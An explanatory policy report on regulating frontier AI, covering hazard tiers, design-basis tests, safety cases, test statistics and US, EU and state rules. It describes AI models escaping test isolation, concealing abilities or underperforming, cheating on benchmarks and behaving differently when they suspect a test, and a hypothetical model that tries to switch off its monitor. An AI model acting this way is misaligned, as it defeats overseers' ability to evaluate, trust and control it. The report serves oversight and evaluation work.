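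Its main remedy is a hazard scale modelled on the DOE's categories and the CDC's biosafety levels. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would set the levels together with the DOE's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control, and each would come with required safeguards. The agencies would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months, with a plan to implement it.

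A team of federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as bank and nuclear examiners do. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would test whether the safeguards match each model's risk and protect it from theft and misuse. They would cover only national security, not content moderation or business decisions.

The third part covers AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions. Such systems would need a documented risk assessment and independent testing before use. Contractors would have to tell the government about known risks, the limits of their tests and any serious incidents. A company could face civil liability and penalties if it knowingly hid a serious risk, recklessly ignored warning signs or misrepresented its system.

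Testing the scale against incidents is one of the proposal's best ideas. Officials could take a model that had caused an incident and check whether the scale would have put it in a high enough level beforehand. Putting health, nuclear and intelligence experts on the same project also makes sense, since no single agency understands all three dangers.

The proposal leaves out some of the hardest decisions, including what would put a model in each level and who would assign it. Its comparison with the CDC doesn't help much, because laboratories usually choose their own biosafety level. The proposal also gives the examiners no explicit power to block a release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three frontier AI bills before Congress would give the government that power.

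Six months is a tight deadline for defining levels that nobody yet knows how to measure. The agencies could meet it by starting with rough levels based on existing tests and revising them often. Other governments are also working on tiers. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, has an appendix on grading AI risks. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) records that an international group of AI scientists meeting in London in April 2026 recommended tiered oversight of biological misuse. If these scales use different measures, a model could count as low-risk in one country and high-risk in another.

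### Why AI is harder to put in a tier

Microbes mutate, and scientists can alter them, but an ordinary sample of tuberculosis bacteria has much the same properties in any laboratory, and better equipment for studying it doesn't make it more dangerous. But as Ziosi and colleagues point out, a frontier model's abilities depend on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and what other systems it works with.

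Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten, and its developer puts it in a low tier. A customer then connects the model, unchanged, to a program that lets it try again after each failure. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 88%.

The DOE's categories are a better precedent here than biosafety levels because they apply to a whole facility and depend on what is in it. Before a contractor changes a building or process, it has to check whether the change falls outside the approved safety analysis. If it does, the DOE has to approve it first. An AI developer could follow a similar rule before it gives a model a new tool, a longer working time or access to another company's systems. The developer could apply this rule to its own services but not to every customer's software, so the original tier also needs a safety margin.

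Even with this rule, the measurement would be much less reliable than weighing plutonium. The DOE can add fractions of its thresholds because radiation doses from different materials add up, but abilities don't combine so neatly. A model with half of the skills needed for an attack might be useless to the attacker, or it might supply exactly the half that was missing. An AI system might also conceal an ability during a test.

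Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, makes its tier almost permanent. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, just as a laboratory can destroy a stock of virus, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Biosafety levels were not meant for this situation, because they govern work inside a laboratory rather than the deliberate release of a microbe.

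*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey by the British research institute GovAI, describes five practices: filtering the training data, training the model to behave safely, monitoring its use, controlling access and testing it before release. Once the weights are public, the developer can't monitor other people's copies or control who uses them. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, and may be able to restore the filtered knowledge. Testing before release is therefore the last reliable chance to prevent harm. It should cover what skilled people could make the model do after modifying it, and allow for better tools in later years.

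*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in regulation, including the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible release. A hazard scale could address this gap by placing a model in a higher tier when its weights are public than when it runs as a service that the company can switch off. The higher tier would burden researchers and small firms that depend on free models, so it should apply only where tests show a serious danger.

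### A design-basis test for AI

A design-basis test for AI would name an event, assume that something else has also failed, and set a result the company must achieve. The entries below are invented, and a regulator would need evidence before setting the figures.

| Event | Assumed additional failure | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| A user gets round the model's refusals | One screening system misses the request | Another layer stops the answer, and staff learn of the attempt within an hour |
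| An agent tries to leave its test environment | The monitoring model misses it | The agent can't reach outside systems |
| An employee tries to copy the weights | One access control fails | No usable copy leaves the company |
| The monitoring service goes down | The person on duty doesn't respond | Agents doing high-risk work stop automatically |

The second entry reflects a real event described in OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. During internal cyber tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into another company's systems. After one company has an accident, a regulator could add an entry like this to the list and require every other company to pass it.

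The single-failure rule would need to be stricter for AI. Suppose a company trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and uses two copies of the model to screen the questions and answers. Under the nuclear rule, the company could assume that one screen fails and count on the other two layers. But a trick that fools one copy may fool them all, which is the kind of shared weakness that made the earlier estimate about 500 times too low. A better rule would treat all safeguards built on the same model as a single component. The company would then have no layers left after a single failure and would fail the test, unless it added an independent safeguard, such as identity checks for users who want access to sensitive abilities.

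The rule would be hard to apply to models from different companies, because the models may have learned from much of the same data. Regulators could check directly whether tricks that defeat one safeguard also defeat the others. A company should get credit for a separate layer only if few of those tricks also defeat the others.

An AI system also differs from a pipe because people, and perhaps the system itself, can study the test. If a regulator published every detail, developers could train their models to pass those exact cases without making them safer in general. The regulator could instead publish the types of event, keep the individual tests secret and change them each time. But secrecy won't help if the model can recognise a test and behave better during it.

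Touzet and colleagues explain that developers can't yet prove how a model will behave, so pass-or-fail tests are most convincing when the result doesn't depend on its behavior. An engineer can check that a computer has no connection to the outside world whether or not the model on it would try to escape. But this assurance ends once the company connects the model to the internet for customers to use.

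## Arguing that a system is safe enough

A fixed list of tests can miss the accident that matters, so several British industries require operators to write a safety case, a document explaining why their system is safe enough. In some of these industries, the operator can't start work until the regulator accepts the safety case. Researchers and developers began adapting the method to frontier AI in 2024.

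### Claim, argument, evidence and context

A safety case starts with a claim about an outcome. For the level crossing, the claim might be that the risk of a fatal collision is within the railway's limit. The evidence would include test records for the barriers and the obstacle detector. In the argument, the railway explains why those records support the claim, for instance why the detector would still work when the barriers have failed. The railway also has to state the context, such as the speed of the trains and the amount of traffic, and make its case again if it changes.

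The reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise, as Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. For example, if every test of a detector took place in dry weather, a regulator can reject the case without proving that the detector fails in snow.

### What changed after Piper Alpha

Britain formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* by Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026). Offshore oil and gas platforms continued to rely on detailed rules and government inspections.

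On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. A metal plate covered the opening, but gas leaked past it and exploded. Two neighbouring platforms kept sending oil and gas through pipelines connected to the burning platform. The disaster killed 167 people, many of whom had gathered in the accommodation block to wait for rescue. A government inspector had visited the month before, and Lord Cullen's public inquiry found the inspection too superficial to test the platform's safety.

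After Cullen reported in 1990, the government moved offshore safety from the energy department, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive. Regulations made in 1992 required each operator to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident, show that it had made the risks as low as reasonably practicable, and provide a refuge where workers could survive long enough to escape. From late 1995, no platform could operate without an accepted safety case.

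British waters have had no platform disaster on that scale since. Safety cases may be part of the reason, but the government also required emergency shut-off valves on pipelines, and disasters this large were already rare. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), which the government commissioned, concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the crash.

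The most likely cause was fuel touching a very hot air duct. Both the duct and a modification for refuelling in flight created a risk of catastrophic fire, and the safety case failed to deal with either. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards it listed "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, had not read the company's reports. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

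Haddon-Cave thought the main problem was that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The safety case became a paperwork exercise. Cullen had warned against this in his inquiry into a rail crash, calling safety cases "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves", as quoted in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

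Staff at an AI company could easily make the same assumption. If ten models have been released without a disaster, the people writing the safety case for the eleventh may expect to find that it is safe too. The earlier releases are weak evidence of its safety if the new model can do things the others couldn't.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the format encourages this mistake, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. In a mailing-list post, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she adds that reviewers have the same bias. She also thinks regulators would need an impractical amount of expertise to judge every argument individually, so she prefers fixed rules based on past accidents.

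In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the common objection that engineers write safety cases only once the design is finished, but accept another, that confirmation bias is a real danger. They reply that a good case also examines why the system might be unsafe. That describes what authors should do, and the Nimrod team didn't do it. Leveson's alternative is harder to apply to AI, which has few past accidents to base rules on.

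Leveson's remedy for the bias is to have someone try to show that the system is unsafe. At the level crossing, an engineer would look for the combination of ice, traffic and broken equipment most likely to kill someone. This is useful whether or not the regulator requires a safety case, and it works best when the engineer's bonus doesn't depend on opening the crossing on time.

### The AI versions

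Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for a model that anyone with a free account could use. The claim is that the yearly chance of the model causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below one in 10 million, because the model lacks the abilities it would need. The developer allows for a year of better tools and prompts and for a limited amount of further training. Once the model exceeds either allowance, the case expires and the developer has to write a new one.

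Such a case would fill a gap in the companies' safety frameworks, because it would have to explain why their capability thresholds are in the right place.

Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out four arguments in another 2024 paper. A developer could argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model would behave well even without those controls, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument gets weaker as models improve, and the last two depend on methods that nobody has yet shown to be reliable.

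The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since produced a template for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyber attacks and a sketch of a case based on control. Anthropic has sketched parts of cases for more dangerous models, and Google DeepMind published a full argument about one of its models in 2025. None of these documents needed a regulator's acceptance, which is one reason to take seriously Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint that AI developers have diluted the term.

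Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for leaving out much of the established method. In aerospace, a safety case records the decisions that made an engine safe, from the first design to its retirement, and tests are only part of the evidence. AI safety cases mostly cover whether a finished model shows dangerous behaviour just before release. They include little about identifying hazards before training, logging them, or deciding who accepts the remaining risk. In AISI's cyber template, one claim rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

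A developer that identified biological weapons as a hazard before training could filter the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and restrict access to it. Its safety case would cover all three steps. If the developer first considered the hazard just before release, it would have fewer options and a strong commercial reason to find the model safe.

Buhl and colleagues had partly anticipated this criticism. They used the release decision as their main example, but noted that some industries start the case before development and update it throughout a system's life. AI developers can follow aerospace only to a limited extent, because they often discover a model's abilities only after training it, whereas an engine's designers choose what each part does. Feakins and colleagues' worked example has placeholders instead of results, so it shows how to organise a fuller case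 but not whether a real model could pass.

Clymer and colleagues also suggested that reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases, which were originally meant to replace safety cases. This objection is less persuasive, because the risk cases the ministry rejected were Haddon-Cave's proposal for a shorter and clearer kind of safety case. Clymer and colleagues' proposal is much closer to Leveson's remedy, so the ministry's decision is little reason to reject it.

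Touzet and colleagues point out that a safety case can't replace a risk model, because it doesn't aim to list every route to disaster or estimate how likely each one is. They recommend building the risk model first and using it as evidence in the safety case.

### An argument that Gemini cannot scheme

Google DeepMind's safety case argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) followed Leveson's advice by trying to show that the model was not safe to use.

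| Claim | Support | Reviewers' objection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming | The two claims below | The case doesn't define "severe harm" or describe the oversight in detail |
| Scheming would require both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation | Published research and a comparison with human employees | People have caused severe harm without unusual stealth |
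| The model lacks at least one of these abilities | Five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness | The tests are only weak evidence about real use |

The reviewers' main counterexample to the second claim is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers even though nobody had tried to hide the fault. A scheming model would have to make a harmful update look innocent, but it might not need exceptional stealth if ordinary checks can miss a plain mistake. The reviewers' other example, a trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, falls below the $1 billion they use to define severe harm.

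The argument is weakest where it moves from the test results to the third claim. The reviewers found moderate support for the conclusion that the model performs poorly on these tests, but only weak support for the conclusion that it lacks the abilities in real use. The model might do better with different tools or a longer task, and Google DeepMind hadn't ruled out that it was deliberately underperforming.

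The main claim holds if the model lacks either ability, but a model that hid its abilities could do badly on both sets of tests, so one half of the argument may not be a reliable backup for the other. Barrett and colleagues also note that some of these abilities make a product more useful. Google DeepMind therefore has a commercial reason to develop abilities whose absence the case relies on. The case also doesn't specify what result would make it invalid.

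Barrett and colleagues consider the case unusually clear for the field, and could find these faults only because the company published it. They were unsure whether the case had influenced the decision to use the model or was only a research exercise.

### What 30,000 clean tests can show

Tests can support precise claims under the right conditions. Suppose a developer wants to show that an AI agent leaks private data in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of no leaks in *n* independent trials would be 0.9999ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the developer needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

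n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000

If the agent leaked data once, the developer would need about 47,000 trials in total, with no other leaks. If it never leaked data, the developer could estimate the number of trials needed by dividing three by the target failure rate.

Even a successful test may not be reassuring if the system is used heavily. An agent that leaked data in slightly fewer than one in 10,000 tasks and carried out a million tasks a day would still cause almost 100 leaks a day. Testing is even less practical for rare catastrophes. To support Buhl and colleagues' limit of one in 10 million a year by observation alone, a developer would need 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe, so the case has to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of the abilities a catastrophe would require.

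The calculation also depends on conditions that AI tests often don't meet, such as the trials being independent. If a developer writes 300 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times, it has 30,000 trials. But if the model treats all versions of a scenario alike, those trials count as only 300, enough to support a rate of one in 100.

The trials must also resemble real use, which is difficult when customers keep finding new uses and attackers look for the requests most likely to work. The model has to stay the same, so the count may have to restart after an update. The developer also has to notice the failures. If its checks miss half of the leaks, 30,000 trials with no detected leaks support a rate of only one in 5,000.

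### When the model suspects a test

Unlike a pump, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can consider that it might be being tested without behaving differently because of it. Anthropic found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), a forum writer, points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

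Models can behave better or worse in tests than in real use. In a quick experiment that peralice (2026) calls very tentative, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, telling Claude Fable 5.2 that a task was part of a benchmark cut its cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, and all six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Merely telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse.

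A small change in behaviour during testing could undermine the calculation above. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 tasks in real use, but only once in 100,000 when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of trials, its average failure rate in testing is about one in 20,000. It then has a 23% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure, which would appear to show that it fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, when its true failure rate is ten times that limit.

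The developer could throw out every trial in which the model's output showed that it suspected a test. That would leave about 1,200 of the 30,000 trials, only enough to support a rate of one in 400, and the model might have suspected a test in some of those without its output showing it. More realistic tests would help, as would comparing the results with real use, which OpenAI has begun to do.

A developer can also collect trials from a limited release, as long as it can recover from the failures, for example by restoring a deleted file from a backup. But it can't wait for a catastrophic failure to find out whether the model behaves differently outside the test. In the safety case for catastrophic dangers, the developer should assume that the model might behave worse in use than in testing, and show which safeguards would still prevent the harm.

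## Turning risk management into rules for AI developers

The law forbids a North Sea oil company to operate without a safety case, whereas Google DeepMind wrote one for Gemini by choice. Governments can get AI developers to take such steps in several ways, ranging from advice they can ignore to licences they must have before releasing a model.

A hypothetical release shows how much the form matters. A Californian company with $20 billion in yearly revenue plans to release a model called Heron in March 2027, as an online service for customers in America and Europe. The company used 3 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Heron, and its staff have worked with the model since January. Heron is good at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software. In 5,000 safety tests, it tried twice to switch off the program monitoring it.

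### NIST's voluntary framework

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, has four functions. Under "govern", Heron's developer would decide who is responsible for risk and who can stop the release. Under "map", it would work out who will use Heron and whom it could harm. Under "measure", it would run the tests, and under "manage", it would decide what to do about the results, including whether to release Heron.

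A companion profile for generative AI, published in July 2024, lists 12 risks and more than 200 suggested actions. The risks include cyber attacks and help with making weapons, so the profile would prompt the company to examine Heron's hacking. Loss of control is not one of the 12, so Heron's attempts to switch off its monitor do not clearly fit any of them.

NIST planned to review the framework formally by 2028. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change and diversity programmes, a change that would leave the four functions intact. The framework is still voluntary, though some states have given it indirect legal force. In Texas, a company accused of breaking the state's AI law can defend itself by showing that it substantially followed the generative AI profile.

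NIST advises developers to stop if catastrophic risks are present. But like ISO 31000, it lets developers set their own risk limits, so two companies with the same test results could make opposite decisions about Heron.

### Why a company can overlook risks to the public

Companies that use NIST's framework are supposed to consider harm to people and society, which makes the framework broader than ISO 31000. But each company still decides how much weight to give those harms, and it stands to lose much less than the public does.

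Suppose Heron has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. If the company is worth $200 billion, lawsuits can't cost its owners more than that, so their expected loss is at most $200 million. A safeguard that removed the risk for $500 million would prevent twice its cost in expected damage, but the owners would spend more on it than they could expect to save.

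The difference is larger when victims can't trace the harm. A hospital that loses its records to hackers may never learn that the hackers used Heron. The company also has little reason to consider that its release may lead competitors to cut their testing short to catch up. A risk register built around the company's objectives would probably include a lawsuit over Heron, but it could easily omit both harms.

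### Voluntary testing, with pressure

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave security agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for using it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

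A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, and that it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

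Heron's developer could submit the model because of its hacking ability, but the order's test wouldn't examine the attempts to switch off the monitor. If the company published Heron's weights instead, the framework wouldn't apply, even though nobody could reverse the release. The company could also decline to take part.

Declining to take part became riskier within days of the order. On 12 June, the Commerce Department's export controls ended public access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the government approved a wider launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the programme is voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think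 tank further to the right, reaches much the same conclusion.

OpenAI's announcement confirms that the government asked for the limited launch. The Center infers from the timing that OpenAI agreed because it feared being treated as Anthropic was, but this is less certain. A contributor to Just Security, a legal website, argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that had no basis in statute. The government therefore has some of the power of a licensing authority without published criteria. If officials asked Heron's developer to wait but let a rival release a similar model, outsiders couldn't check whether officials had applied the same standard to both.

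In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate White House commitment on internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. They set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company could meet every deadline and still release Heron in March, before its auditor had reported.

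### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Heron's developer is above both thresholds.

The company must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company sets capability thresholds, protects its models from theft and manages the risks of using them internally. When the company releases Heron, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and describe the role of any outside evaluators.

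Under the Act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The company would have to consider Heron's attempts to switch off its monitor when it assesses this risk.

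No official has to approve the release. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.005% of this company's yearly revenue. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a company's own framework.

This kind of rule can discourage firm promises. Releasing Heron violates a framework in which the company says it "will not release" a model that tries to disable its monitor, but probably doesn't violate one in which the company says it "may consider" a delay. The Act limits this problem by requiring the company to publish its reasons within 30 days of any material change to the framework, including one that weakens a promise.

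New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025 and amended the following March, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows California's law but allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The version legislators first passed would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban might have stopped Heron, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it. Illinois legislators have also passed a frontier AI bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

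### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, to train it. Heron's developer would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would pass this threshold, perhaps months before release. It would also have to evaluate the model, protect it from theft and reduce systemic risks. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

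The Act describes the duties briefly, and a code of practice from July 2025 supplies the detail. Developers that sign its safety chapter must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each, they define measurable tiers based on what a model can do and, if they choose, how often it misbehaves. They must state which tiers they accept and why, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. They send a report with their reasoning to the Commission's AI Office, normally by the time of release.

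Suppose Heron's developer will accept a model only if it tries to disable its monitor in no more than one in 10,000 tests. Heron did so twice in 5,000 tests, or once in 2,500, so the company would have to fix the problem or hold the model back. If the company had chosen a limit of one in 1,000, Heron would have passed. The code requires the company to state its limit but doesn't set it. Collman and colleagues found such limits missing from five developers' frameworks. The AI Office can challenge a lax limit, and it is in a much stronger position than an outside critic because it can demand documents and test the model itself.

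Signing the code is optional, and Meta refused in 2025. A company that doesn't sign still has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Heron's developer it would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

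### Three proposals in Congress

By December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues describe the main differences, which would affect Heron as follows:

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
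|---|---|---|---|
| Who would test Heron | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| What the company would need | No binding federal safety standard to meet | Federal approval before release | To meet federal safety standards |
| Distinctive feature | The least prescriptive of the three | A full licensing system | Testing before internal use, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

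The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, had Republican and Democratic sponsors who wanted uniform national standards instead of differing state rules. It would have required risk-management frameworks and independent audits, with requirements that varied by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version doesn't override stronger state laws, and the Republican who led the original with her has not formally joined it.

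Of the three proposals, only the SAFE AI Act would require tests before Heron's developer used the model internally. Such tests matter because staff had been using Heron for two months before its planned release, and a model that can switch off its monitor is dangerous inside the company too. The developer would also be liable for unintended actions that Heron took against outsiders, so it would bear more of the public's losses, though no more than it could pay.

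The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, limit how fast a company's models improve or how much goes into developing them. The center could require human oversight strict enough to prevent fully automated AI research. These powers go well beyond those in the European code or the state laws. To use them fairly, regulators would need a reliable measure of capability growth, and the developer would hold most of the data.

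The three House sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, one of them a Republican, released an outline of the bill on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

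None of the three bills is likely to pass soon. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Duball reported in September that President Trump still opposed federal legislation.

### How companies' own frameworks score

California's law and the European code both rely on safety frameworks that developers write themselves, so their effect depends heavily on what those frameworks contain. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic the highest at 34% and Cohere the lowest at 8%.

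Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice found anywhere in the group:

| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governing risk | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The large gap in governance suggests that companies could improve quickly by copying one another. For example, seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Analysis would be harder to improve, since even a company that combined the best existing practices would score only 39%. This fits Ziosi and colleagues' finding that most of the unresolved scientific disagreements concern analysis.

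Most companies scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their safeguards against loss of control were mostly plans for research. A company with such a framework might have no set response to Heron's attempts to switch off its monitor.

All six researchers did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They took their benchmark from an earlier paper led by one of the six, Siméon Campos. The low scores they gave therefore partly reflect their own view of good practice, and different criteria or weights could change the ranking. They published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so a company can dispute any of them. The scores measure what companies have written down, and actual practice may be better or worse.

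In the same month, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, separately assessed a wider range of safety practices at eight companies and gave none an overall grade above C+. Anthropic and Google have both revised their frameworks since these assessments, so the scores show the common weaknesses of 2025 better than they show which company is ahead now.

### Guidance or law

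Policy analysts call voluntary standards and commitments "soft law". The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, from September 2026, says soft law is fast and flexible and gives companies a part in writing the rules they will follow. The American testing framework took two months to write, while the draft SAFE AI Act would take full effect only 18 months after Congress passed it.

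Soft law also lets governments learn before they write a rule into statute. A law passed in 2023 might have defined dangerous models by that year's tests, many of which are too easy for today's models. Guidance is easier to revise than a law, and it does less damage than a ban if it turns out to be wrong.

The Federation mainly objects that nothing legally prevents a company from abandoning a voluntary commitment. It warns that treating soft law as permanent could lead to a decade of promises without enforceable accountability. Scores ranging from 8% to 34% suggest that voluntary practice is already uneven. Anthropic has also replaced its promise to pause with a weaker one. A careful company can lose customers to a careless one, so voluntary rules put the heaviest burden on the companies that follow them.

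Companies also try to influence binding rules. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. A company's support for legislation is therefore poor evidence that the legislation is strict.

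Binding law is most justified for duties that will still make sense when the technology changes. Legislators could require developers to test models before using them internally, to publish the level of risk they accept, and to obey an order to stop. A regulator could then set the tests and thresholds in guidance that it revises every few months. Europe does roughly this with a short law and a detailed code, although the code lets developers decide what level of risk is acceptable. A government could set minimum standards for acceptable risk too, perhaps using the kind of hazard scale proposed in November.

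The voluntary American programme could supply part of such a system. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the government's new test provides a basis for mandatory review, because officials can't enforce a threshold they can't measure. The test would need to cover more than hacking before officials could use it to decide whether to allow Heron's release. They would also have to publish the criteria, even if they kept the test questions secret, so that a company could appeal against a refusal and the public could question an approval.

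## Checking developers from outside

Many rules for AI developers rely on information that only the developer has. A regulator would learn that Heron had tried to switch off its monitor only if the company reported it or an outsider had the right to inspect. Nuclear, banking and aviation regulators have several ways to find out for themselves what companies are doing, each with a known weakness.

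### Licences and resident inspectors

A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a power reactor in the United States. It submits a safety analysis, which the NRC's engineers question, and pays for their time by the hour. The NRC can refuse the licence, but its reviewers mainly see what the applicant has chosen to write down.

The NRC therefore also keeps its own inspectors at the plants, usually two or more at each site. Plant owners fund them through compulsory fees, but the NRC hires them and normally reassigns them within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the plant's staff. Federal rules give them "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to a regular employee's, and forbid the plant to announce their arrival. The NRC can shut down a plant based on what they find.

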